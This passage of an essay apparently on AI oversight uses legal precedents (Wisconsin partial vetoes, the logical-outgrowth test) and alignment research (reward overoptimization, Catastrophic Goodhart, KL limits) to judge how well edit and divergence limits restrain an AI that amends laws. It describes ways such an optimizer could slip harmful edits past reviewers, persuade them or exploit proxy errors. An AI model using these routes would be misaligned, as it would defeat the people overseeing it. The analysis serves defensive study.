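Every amendment wins two votes out of three, yet the third district ends up with almost all the money. This works only if the districts don't look ahead. A final vote between the last version and the original proposal would undo this result, though it would not stop the AI from proposing only the first amendment.

### What a reader could have foreseen

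An independent body would need a standard to apply, and lawyers have several. One is the "logical outgrowth" test, which limits how far a US agency's final rule may differ from the draft it published for comment. The governing statute gives little guidance, so the courts developed the test, starting with a 1974 case.

According to the US Department of Transportation, a final rule passes if readers of the draft should have anticipated the change was possible. Courts also consider whether a new round of comments would give people their first chance to raise criticisms that might convince the agency. Courts therefore compare the final rule with what the draft led people to expect, which can be much broader than the draft's wording.

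A halved lead limit could pass this way. The agency had asked whether 100 micrograms left an appropriate margin of safety and whether it should consider the effects of lead on especially vulnerable workers. The majority held that these questions gave sufficient warning that the limit might fall. A dissenting judge called this reasoning "wholly illogical", because the agency had never said it was considering 50 micrograms and nobody had submitted evidence on whether industry could afford that limit.

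The emissions rule concerned penalties for manufacturers whose vehicles miss a standard. These penalties were available only if substantial work "will be required" to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency changed the tense of this phrase and called the change a clarification, but the court found that the criterion now depended on past work instead of future work. Nothing in the draft had suggested that this criterion might change.

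Courts have also rejected larger changes because the draft didn't raise them. The Department of Agriculture proposed to keep flavored milk in a food program for women and young children, then removed it after commenters objected to the sugar. A court rejected the change in 1985 because the draft had named the foods being examined for sugar, and flavored milk wasn't among them. In 2005, the D.C. Circuit rejected a maximum air speed for certain coal-mine tunnels after the mine-safety agency had proposed a minimum. The D.C. Circuit (2010) was more lenient about a later mine-safety rule, holding that a required volume of refuge space per miner was a logical outgrowth of the draft.

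The test's result is fairly predictable when a draft omits an issue, but much less so when the draft contains an open-ended question, which an AI could exploit. If the drafters of the housing Act had written that they "welcome views on how long payments should last", a longer term would be foreseeable, and reviewers would have to decide whether 900 years was still a surprise. Drafters who wanted to restrain the AI would therefore have a reason to ask the public as little as possible.

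The test also has a different purpose, which is to protect the people who read an agency's draft. The courts don't protect the agency in this way because it wrote the draft and is entitled to change its mind. When an AI amends someone else's proposal, the people who wrote it need protection too, because they may reject an amendment that readers could fully have foreseen.

### Staying between two bills

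When the US House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they can appoint negotiators, called conferees, to produce a single text. The conferees may settle differences between the versions, but they may not add material that neither chamber passed. If one version spends $100 million and the other $150 million, the conferees may agree on any figure in between.

This standard compares the result with two human texts instead of one, and it is very predictable for sums of money. It is looser when one chamber has replaced the other's entire text, since almost everything is then in dispute. It also depends on whether the chambers are willing to enforce it. In 1996, the Senate's presiding officer found that an aviation bill broke the rule by including a provision that favored Federal Express. Senators voted to overturn that decision, which left the rule with little force in the Senate until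 Congress restored it in 2000. The House can waive its own version of the rule before a vote.

An AI that stays between two proposals on every point can still produce a policy that neither side wanted. Suppose one bill pays $200 a month to 10,000 renters, which costs $24 million a year, and another pays $100 a month to 16,000 renters and homeowners, which costs $19.2 million. The AI could take the higher payment from the first and the wider eligibility from the second. Each provision would come from a human bill, but the result would cost $38.4 million a year, 60% more than the more expensive bill. Reviewers would have to apply the standard to the total as well as to each provision.

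### Amendment or revision

California's voters can amend the state constitution by petition and popular vote, but a revision has to come from the legislature or a constitutional convention before it goes to the voters. The California Supreme Court distinguishes the two by the quantity and the nature of the changes, and either can be enough to make a measure a revision.

The measure in *McFadden v. Jordan* (1948) had more than 21,000 words and would have substantially altered at least 15 of the constitution's 25 articles. But the provision in *Raven v. Deukmejian* (1990) changed only one section. It would have barred California's courts from giving criminal defendants more protection under a list of state rights than the US Constitution gives them. The court held that this was a revision, because it would have transferred the power to interpret those rights from California's judges to the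 US Supreme Court.

The court reasoned similarly in *Legislature v. Weber* (2024), about a measure that would have required voters to approve every new state tax and taken many decisions about fees away from government agencies. The court unanimously removed it from the ballot as a revision because it would have greatly changed who may raise money. But in *Strauss v. Horton* (2009), the court upheld a 14-word measure that ended new same-sex marriages. The measure took a right away from many people, but the court classed it as an amendment because it left the structure of government intact.

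So the court compares the proposed constitution with the existing one, looking mainly at who has the power to decide what. This test makes extreme cases easy to predict, but it sets no exact point at which a change in the balance of power becomes a revision. Other states have their own formulas, such as the "germane" and "workable law" tests that Wisconsin's courts have applied to the governor's partial vetoes.

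The housing Act is not a constitution, but a reviewing body could borrow all three ideas:

| | Could readers have foreseen it? | Does it lie between two human bills? | Does the power to decide stay where it was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | No, unless the drafters had raised the end date | Only if a rival bill ran as long | Yes |
| Edit B | Arguable, since the proposal mentions owners | Yes, if a rival bill paid them | Yes |
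| Edit C | Probably not | Only if a rival bill gave the office this power | No, the office gains power over eligibility |

No court has ruled on anything like these edits, and a judge could well disagree about edit B. But the California approach is useful for edit C, which is hard to catch with a word count or a forecast. A reviewer who checks only whether an edit changes who decides would let edits A and B through, but would notice that edit C gave the housing office power, even if the office never used it.

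### Whether people could keep up

A person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 690 years to read Roberto Calderoli's 82 million amendments at one a minute. An AI that had to obtain approval would presumably submit only its preferred version of each policy, leaving far less to review. If a government amended 1,000 policies a year and a panel spent two days on each, ten panels could review them all. The length of the edits matters more than the number of policies, because a panel could easily review ten changed words in two days but not a rewritten tax code. A limit on edits would therefore help reviewers, even though it doesn't measure what an edit does.

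Repeated public consultation is slower. In February 2002, the US aviation regulator proposed to clarify that drug tests covered subcontractors. Commenters replied that this would impose new costs, and the regulator reopened the issue in May 2004. The second round helped the regulator in court in 2007, when judges cited it as evidence that everyone had had a chance to object. Reviewers could reserve repeated consultation for amendments that nobody could have foreseen, and approve the correction of a misprint the same day.

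Reviewers would also have to limit how many times the AI may try again. Suppose they miss 5% of harmful amendments, and the AI may submit another after each rejection. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one harmful amendment passes within 20 attempts is 64%. With a single attempt, the chance is 5%, or higher if the AI can predict what the reviewers will miss.

### Vague standards

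The split over lead shows that judges can read the same draft and disagree about what it implied. A government could hardly plan around such a standard, and people with similar cases might get different results.

However, a vague standard has one advantage against a capable optimizer. If the limit is ten changed words, the AI can search every edit up to that limit and stop there. This is harder when it doesn't know where the limit is. The advantage shrinks as the AI learns to predict its reviewers, which should become easier with every decision they publish, and it would disappear if the AI could predict them perfectly.

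Requiring a unanimous panel makes the boundary harder to exploit. If each of five reviewers independently approves 20% of some class of harmful amendments, all five approve only about 0.03% of them. But a unanimous panel also rejects more honest corrections. If each reviewer independently approves 95% of those, all five approve only 77%. The benefit also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes, which they may not do if they all hear the same misleading explanation.

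### Reviewers who listen to the AI

This last problem has become more serious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a human or an AI. The fourth measured donations to charity.

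The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them by about 13. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. Debaters who then trained against the AI narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

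The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. Reviewers might well accept an AI's claim that "terms" is just the modern word for "form".

The participants were online volunteers discussing general positions. Unlike reviewers of an amended law, they had no text to check and no responsibility for the outcome. Lawyers on a review panel should be harder to persuade, but knowing more about the issue made only a limited difference in the experiments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

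Limiting how much the AI may say would make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about 55 words at a human pace, it did no better than elite debaters who had received two four-hour coaching sessions. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the researchers suspect that the volume of claims accounts for most of its advantage. But an AI that persuades as well as coached elite debaters is still a strong advocate. Instructions alone also didn't keep the messages short enough, so the researchers had to readjust the target length every day.

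Reviewers could also wait before deciding. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A few weeks might remove some of the effect, but the study didn't measure that, and many policies can't wait ten months. An approved amendment would also be harder to reverse than an opinion in a survey.

The simplest precaution is to have the AI submit its amendment without any explanation. Reviewers would take longer because they would have to work out the effects themselves, but the AI could not persuade them in conversation. The AI would still choose the text, however, and a capable optimizer whose amendments need approval has a reason to prefer those whose harms people overlook. Reviewers could look for such harms with a second AI that argues against each amendment. This would restore some balance, although Hackenburg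 and colleagues warn that when both sides rely on such systems, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue.

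## Do small edits make small changes?

Anyone who limits an AI by counting edits must assume that small edits usually make small changes. This was largely true of the EU acts that Hermansson and Cross studied, where the number of edited words explained 84% of the variation in the number of substantive amendments in a text. Edits A, B and C are counterexamples, but the housing Act is fictional. Wisconsin's governors should provide better evidence, because since 1930 they have been skilled editors who wanted to change policy but had to obey a rule about which edits they could make.

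### An editor who may only delete

In November 1930, Wisconsin's voters gave the governor the power to approve a spending bill "in whole or in part". The approved part becomes law, and the legislature can restore the rest only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Many other states let the governor veto an "item", meaning a complete spending proposal. In 1935, Wisconsin's supreme court held that a "part" could be smaller than an item, and it later let governors strike single words and digits.

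An AI that may only delete words can still change a policy substantially, because it chooses which words remain. Each of the 48 words in the housing Act can be kept or deleted, so there are 2^48, or about 280 trillion, ways to shorten it. That is 48 bits of choice, compared with 22 bits for an AI that may replace one word in any of ten such proposals. Most of the shortened texts are nonsense, but some are clear. Deleting "earning under $40,000 a year" from section 1 leaves "A household receives $200 a month", so every household that rents would be paid, whatever its income.

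Governors took decades to make much use of this freedom. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Reference Bureau's *Executive Partial Veto of 2023 Senate Bill 70* (2023), no governor made more than two partial vetoes in a budget bill between 1935 and 1967. An observer in 1967 would have had more than 30 years of evidence that the power to delete was harmless. But the 1969 budget had 27 partial vetoes, and the 1991 budget had 457. Governors also used the power more boldly. One bill let local voters demand a referendum on certain tax increases, and the governor made the referendums compulsory by striking words. Another let taxpayers give $1 of their own money to a public campaign fund, and the governor's deletions let them make the state pay the dollar instead. The court upheld these vetoes in 1976 and 1978.

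### The court's tests

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Lemieux v. Evers* (2025), the majority lists four tests for a veto that deletes text:

- What remains must be a "complete, entire, and workable law".
- The bill must itself contain an appropriation of public money.
- The result may not be "totally new, unrelated or non-germane" to the original bill.
- The governor may strike words, letters or numbers, but may not make a new word by striking letters, or a new sentence by joining parts of two or more sentences.

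Judges apply the first test by reading only the text that remains, so they don't measure its distance from an earlier version. The germaneness test compares a law with the original bill, but the law passes if it deals with the same subject. Edits A, B and C would all pass both tests.

The last test contains two bans that voters added to the constitution. In 1988, the court upheld vetoes that created new words from the letters of old ones. Voters banned that method in 1990 and banned joining parts of different sentences in 2008, but neither ban mentions digits.

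### From two years to 402

Wisconsin caps the revenue that a school district may raise per pupil. For the 2023–25 budget, Governor Tony Evers proposed to raise the cap by $350 in the first year and $650 in the second, and then in line with inflation. The legislature agreed to $325 in each of the two years and nothing after that. Evers then vetoed parts of four sections. In section 402, he changed only the words that say which years get the $325:

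| | Text |
|---|---|
| Bill as passed | for the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year |
| After the veto | for 2023–2425 |

The first version appears in the court's opinion and the second in the statutes that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes. Comparing them shows that Evers removed seven whole words, four digits and a dash. Popular accounts describe the edit differently. The broadcaster WPR reported that he struck "digits and a hyphen". The State Democracy Research Initiative's *LeMieux v. Evers* (2024), a page by a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes him as striking a hyphen and a "20" to turn "2025" into "2425", but the sentence contained no "2025".

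That is an edit distance of 42 characters, or nine words, so a ten-word limit would have allowed the change to this section. An AI that could replace words would need only two edits, changing "and" to "to" and "2024–25" to "2424–25".

Under the legislature's version, the cap would have risen by $650 per pupil over two years and then stopped rising. After the veto it rises by $325 every year, which adds up to $130,650 per pupil over 402 years if nobody changes the law. Evers wrote in his veto message that the increases would continue "effectively in perpetuity". He made the same kind of change as edit A, although he could not add any characters.

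A later legislature can stop the increases long before 2425, but only by passing a new law, which the governor can veto. Under the original text, a governor who wanted another increase in 2025 needed the legislature to agree. A forecast limited to the two budget years would have missed this change in who has to act, because both versions add $325 in each of those years.

### Two proposed limits and a dissent

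The state senate voted to override the veto, but the assembly held no vote. Two taxpayers then sued. They accepted that the veto passed the court's existing tests but argued for two further limits.

One proposed limit was that the governor may only make things smaller. In 1995, the court had let a governor cross out $350,000 and write in $250,000, reasoning that the smaller sum was "part" of the larger one. The taxpayers argued that 402 years are not part of two years, but the court limited the 1995 reasoning to appropriations. Justice Rebecca Dallet, who voted with the majority, added that a general rule of this kind would conflict with the decisions of 1976 and 1978, since a compulsory referendum is not part of an optional one.

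Forbidding the AI to increase any number would stop edit A and be easy to check, but reducing a number can change a policy just as much. If the AI deletes one zero from the $40,000 income limit in the housing Act, the limit becomes $4,000 and hardly any household qualifies.

The taxpayers also argued that the 1990 ban covers digits as well as letters. The court replied that "10", unlike "ten", contains no letters. It upheld the veto by four votes to three on 18 April 2025. The majority called a 400-year change "significant and attention-grabbing", but held that the constitution sets no limit on how much a partial veto may change policy. The taxpayers had not asked the court to overrule its earlier decisions, and the State Democracy Research Initiative notes that four of the seven justices said they were open to reconsidering them. The ruling is therefore good evidence that the veto met the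 existing tests, but weak evidence that most justices approved of them.

Justice Brian Hagedorn, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, accused the majority of treating a bill as "alphanumeric ingredients" from which the governor can make any law. He argued that a veto is a power to refuse, so it cannot create a policy that the legislature never passed. He preferred the court's 1935 reasoning, under which a governor could remove only separable parts, and what remained had to be a law that legislators would have wanted on its own. He also cited a 1978 partial dissent in which Justice Connor Hansen warned that only "the limitations on one's imagination" would restrain a governor who could delete anything. A capable optimizer could search through the possible deletions instead of relying on imagination.

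Hagedorn's rule does not depend on the size of an edit. To apply it to the housing Act, somebody would have to decide whether the drafters would have wanted the Act without its exclusion of homeowners. The answer would probably be no, so edit B would fail.

In 2025, some legislators circulated a more mechanical rule that would let the governor veto only entire sections or reduce appropriations. That rule would have prevented the 400-year veto. It would protect the housing Act less, because striking all of section 2 brings in the homeowners, as edit B does, and striking section 5 makes the payments permanent.

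### A ban on an effect

On 3 November 2026, voters approved, by 50.7% to 49.3%, an amendment that stops governors from using the partial veto to create or raise a tax or fee. It does not undo the 2023 veto but would prevent a similar one, according to WXPR's *Two Republican constitutional amendments pass, one fails. Here’s what that means*. Sterling Knoche, a lawyer at the State Democracy Research Initiative, told the station that this amendment limits the purpose of a veto, while the two earlier amendments limited its technical form.

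The bans of 1990 and 2008 each prohibited one kind of edit, so governors could still look for others. The new ban is on an effect, so it applies whichever characters the governor strikes. Suppose a governor deleted "on hotel stays" from section 3 of the housing Act, leaving "A 1% levy funds the payments". If that broadened the levy, the amendment would forbid the deletion even though its drafters had never thought of it.

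But somebody has to decide what counts as raising a tax. The 2023 veto didn't raise any tax directly; it allowed school boards to collect more, and each board decides whether to do so. Edit C presents the same difficulty, because its effect also depends on how an office later uses a power.

The ban also covers only the effect it names. In 2017, Governor Scott Walker used a partial veto to turn a one-year restriction on school districts into one lasting 1,001 years. The restriction stopped districts from raising taxes for energy-efficiency projects, so a ban on raising taxes would seem to allow such a veto. In 2020, the court struck down three of Evers's earlier vetoes, including two that didn't raise a tax. One of those two had turned a fund for replacing school buses into a fund for alternative fuels, and the other had turned grants for local roads into general local grants.

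The amendment came more than three years after the veto because two successive legislatures had to pass it before the voters could decide. An AI that amended 1,000 policies a year would amend more than 3,000 in that time.

Legislators can defend against partial vetoes more quickly by changing how they write bills. *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) describes a 2024 literacy bill that created an account but put $0 in it. Evers vetoed parts of the bill, and the court held unanimously that he could not, because a bill that sets aside no money is not an appropriation bill. Legislators can therefore put a program in one bill and its funding in another, so that the governor can only accept or reject the program as a whole.

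People who write proposals for an AI could similarly mark some sections as closed to amendment. Locking sections 2 and 5 of the housing Act would rule out edits A and B. But the drafters would have to realize in advance that section 4 needed a lock too, and stop the AI from adding "Despite section 5, payments continue" elsewhere.

### Models that people ask to edit lightly

Evers looked for deletions that would achieve what he wanted. A language model can change a text's meaning even when nobody has given it a reason to. Abdulhai and colleagues reported this in March 2026, after GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku had revised 86 student essays using the same expert comments as the students. Each model received five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

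The researchers used embeddings to measure changes in the essays' meaning. The models changed the meaning most when they completed or expanded the essays. Even their lightest edits changed it more than the students' revisions did, and mostly shifted it in one direction.

The researchers also measured how much the vocabulary changed, using a divergence between the word frequencies of the two drafts. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general instruction, many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7, and Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, although it changed the meaning least of the three models. Even when the models had to make minimal edits, they used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. The students typically changed the frequency of such word classes by less than 5%.

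Some of this movement probably reflects changes in style, and embeddings often miss a reversal of position, so we can't tell from the map how many essays changed sides. Individual examples are more convincing. One student gave the arguments for and against self-driving cars and concluded that the benefits were greater. Under the general instruction, GPT-5-mini kept the benefits in detail but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. The conclusion is the same, but the reader no longer learns what the student's specific objections were.

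The expert's comments may also have conflicted with the instructions. Some concerned claims and evidence, which a model that only corrected grammar could not have addressed. But the students had the same comments and changed their essays less, and the models changed emotional language more when they were not given the comments.

The experiment tests whether models obey an instruction, not whether an enforced limit works. A program that rejected every revision with more than ten changed words would have stopped most of the heavy rewriting. It would not reliably have protected the meaning, because swapping two nouns would reverse a student's claim that the perks do not outweigh the cons. The results are also limited to essays. A model might take more care with a statute, but changes in wording matter more there because a court may have to apply the exact words.

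Small changes have a larger combined effect when they go in the same direction. Suppose an AI edits 1,000 spending bills of equal size and accidentally changes the cost of each by 0.5%. If increases and decreases are equally likely, they mostly cancel, and total spending typically changes by about 0.016%. If all the changes are increases, total spending rises by the full 0.5%. A limit on the size of each edit doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

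People may also fail to notice that a text no longer expresses their view. In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than among people without access. The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the people who had written alone. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weak opinions may simply have used it more. If the model did cause the change, a disavowal test would miss some of it, because people can be content with a text that differs from what they would have written.

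### Amendments that benefit from being small

Amy McKay studied microlegislation in amendments to the Affordable Care Act. Lobbyists who want such amendments have a reason to keep them short, because busy legislators can accept a short amendment easily and opponents may overlook it.

In the housing Act, a company that rents out hotel rooms by the month might ask to change the levy on "hotel stays" to a levy on "short hotel stays". Adding that one word would let the company stop paying. The fund would lose a little money, and no other hotel would lose enough to campaign against the change. A limit on total spending would not prevent this change, because the payments to households would stay the same.

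The 400-year veto was also a small edit, but it made national news within days, and the senate voted to reverse it. It survived because the rules protected it, so better detection would not have helped. Detection is the main difficulty with microlegislation, though. Sanders and Schneier predict that lobbyists will use AI to produce much more of it, which is plausible but still only a prediction. McKay's amendments are evidence that people seek narrow changes in the law, but not of how much effect an amendment of a given length can have.

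### Averages and chosen edits

The Wisconsin budget allows a rough comparison between the size of an edit and its effect. The Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau's *Summary of Partial Vetoes of 2023 Wisconsin Act 19* (2023) lists the sections that each veto changed and estimates what it did to the state budget over two years. Six of the 51 vetoes are enough to show how loose the connection can be:

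| What the veto did | Sections changed | Effect on the state budget, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a school-aid program in the statutes without restoring its funds | 7 | None |
| Cancelled tax cuts in the two highest income brackets | 6 | $2,736 million more revenue |
| Cancelled a grant to one charter school | 5 | $0.75 million less spending |
| Extended the school revenue increase by 400 years | 4 | None listed |
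| Cancelled a plan for a university campus | 2 | $3.35 million less spending |
| Cancelled an update of the tax-withholding tables | 1 | $603 million more revenue |

The veto that changed the most sections had no effect on the budget, while the one that changed the fewest moved more than $600 million. These vetoes are examples rather than a random sample, sections vary in length, and money is only one kind of effect.

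This doesn't contradict the EU result, because the drafters there could use as many words as an amendment needed. A governor who may only delete, or a lobbyist who hopes nobody will notice, has to make the change with whatever small edits are available.

Suppose a 5,000-word statute has 15,000 sensible one-word edits, and one in 1,000 of them changes the policy drastically. If 525 amendments, the number in the EU study, were random draws from these edits, the chance that none was drastic would be 59%. In that case, researchers could reasonably conclude that one-word edits are harmless. Yet the statute has 15 drastic edits, and a capable optimizer would find any that its objective favors.

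The notorious vetoes may be rare. Wisconsin's governors have made thousands of partial vetoes, and many simply removed a grant or a reporting requirement, as a reader would expect from the deleted text. That is a good reason to expect small changes from an editor who isn't searching for large ones, and to use edit counts to decide which human amendments to read first. It doesn't justify relying on edit counts to restrain a capable optimizer, because the highest-scoring edit may be harmful even if the average edit is harmless.

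Repeating the EU study with amendments chosen by a strong model would test this directly. The model would receive the same acts and try to change their effects as much as possible, under limits ranging from one word to several hundred. Lawyers would then rate how much the effects changed, without knowing which limit applied. If the ratings rose steadily with the limit, governments could reduce the risk by setting a lower one. If the model achieved most of the effect with two or three words, a lower limit would mainly prevent it from correcting mistakes.

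## Does a divergence limit hold against a strong optimizer?

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on KL divergence limits. They optimized a language model increasingly hard for a flawed score and recorded how the quality of its answers changed as it moved away from the original model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the flawed score comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Measuring true quality would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a larger reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score, using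 either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, which gradually makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell while the proxy's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how fast quality improves at the start, and *β* how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. On the first curve, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at 3 nats, the whole gain is lost by 12. On the second curve, the gain is lost at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, or about 6 nats, and it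 correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 drafts, or 10 nats.

One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten drafts, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the highest-scoring draft described a tornado. The proxy scored it above the sponge, but the gold model scored it below average.

These curves suggest that a government could find a good radius by experiment. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters performed best at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the radius might not have to shrink as the AI grows. But they compared only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may no longer hold for models that can do so.

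The right radius also depends on how the AI searches. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-*n* to reach the same quality, and Gao and colleagues note that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change behavior substantially within a small KL budget. A radius that is safe for an AI that ranks drafts may therefore be unsafe for one that searches more precisely.

### How much data a radius needs

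*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues could not say exactly how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. In their mathematical model, the true quality of each answer comes from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the AI knows only the results of *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. Under a KL limit of *K* nats, the average gain in quality is at most

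*σ* √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, a looser limit cannot raise this bound, but it still gives the AI more room to exploit errors. If every comparison is relevant, the logarithm is 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 nats for a million. A thousand times as much data doesn't even double the useful radius.

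Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak quality grew very slowly with more data, roughly as the square root of ln *M*. The exact formula is uncertain because a plain logarithm fit about as well for their smallest proxy.

Comparisons between whole statutes would be expensive, and few would be relevant to the next policy. With 1,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, the useful radius is at most 3.0 nats. In the invented housing Act example, always making edit B, which brings in the homeowners, takes 3.9 nats and so falls outside that radius.

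*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a peak. It studies an AI that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed score based on outcomes. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is catastrophic unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. A KL limit is one way to attempt this, but it has to restrict the AI's harmful options as well as its average behavior.

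### Rare errors that raise the average

Aouad and colleagues assume that quality follows a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what can happen if the proxy objective is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. The proxy score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as *t* grows, the probability of an error above *t* eventually falls more slowly than e^(−*kt*) for every positive *k*.

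They prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, an AI can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The AI acts exactly as people do most of the time, but with probability *c*/*t* it picks something with a score above *t*. This adds at least about *c* points to the average, however large *t* is. As *t* grows, the AI does this less often, and the divergence shrinks to zero.

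For a numerical case, suppose that among human amendments the probability of an error above *t* points is 1/*t*³, for any *t* of at least 1. The average error is then 1.5 points, and errors above *t* average 1.5*t*. An AI that makes such errors with probability 100/*t* adds about 150 points to its average score:

| Size of error (*t*) | Probability among people | Probability for the AI | KL divergence |
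|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 10% | 1.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 1% | 0.22 nats |
| 100,000 | 10^−15 | 0.1% | 0.027 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.01% | 0.003 nats |

If the errors are unrelated to the true value, the policies are on average no better than before, and all 150 points are error. Tightening the limit doesn't help, because the AI can move down the table.

An AI that took the best of a million drafts would gain about as much from these errors, roughly 135 points, but its KL divergence would be 12.8 nats. The capable optimizer needs so little divergence because it chooses texts that nobody would find by sampling. A maximum-ratio limit prevents this, and with a ratio of 100, the AI can raise the average error only to about 7 points.

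The trick works only if the error is heavy-tailed. If the probability of an error above *t* were e^(−*t*), adding 150 points would take at least 145 nats of divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such behavior exists, but not that training would find it. They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, where the scores of ordinary text from a language model were close to a bell curve. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by only 0.026 points.

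Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a KL limit safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, loosening a KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. This seems to contradict the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true value are not independent. In one of their examples, the proxy errs only on answers of middling quality, so strong selection favors overrated middling answers over excellent ones.

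Capping the score, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, would remove the heavy tails. But Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort an objective when the real stakes are also heavy-tailed, as with a stock trader's profits. Many stakes in public policy are heavy-tailed too. If flood deaths above 1,000 don't affect the score, the AI has no reason to prefer a dam that limits a disaster to 1,000 deaths over one that allows 100,000.

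### Close to the model, far from people

So far we have assumed that the base distribution accurately describes how people act. In practice, it would probably be a language model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to such a model does not guarantee staying close to people.

Suppose human drafters never write a certain clause, but their imitator writes it in one of every 1,000 drafts, and an AI copies the imitator exactly. The AI's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the drafters' divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. But the AI's divergence from the drafters is infinite, because the AI sometimes writes a clause the drafters never write.

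Developers train imitators by reducing the second of these three divergences. It heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to something people never do. This usually matters little because the imitator rarely does those things, but a capable optimizer can look for the ones that score well and do them all the time.

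Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It starts by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, then updates the weights on the evidence.

One hypothesis is that drafters will keep acting as they have so far. Another is that they will do so until the first day every hotel in the country is closed, and from then on will write whatever maximizes the AI's score. If the hotels have never all closed, both hypotheses fit the record equally well, and the only evidence against the second is that its description is longer.

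Each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's initial weight, so if the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, it starts with about a millionth of the first's weight. The same construction works for every other hypothesis about the drafters, so when the hotels close, the imitator assigns score-maximizing behavior a probability of at least about one in a million. The AI can then switch to that behavior with a total divergence of at most 13.9 nats over all its later decisions, because the imitator's probability for the new behavior rises once it has begun.

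The 20 bits are illustrative, and a real description could be much longer. Its length depends on how simply one can describe the AI's objective, the new event and the target score, not on how much the imitator has learned about people. A longer record helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, and the benefit grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

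This argument's main weakness is that no computer can run the ideal imitator. Real language models might be better or worse at ruling out strange behavior, so Cohen and colleagues tested one.

### The teacher who said nothing

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. An AI trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply was in tone, and that rating was the AI's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The AI's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

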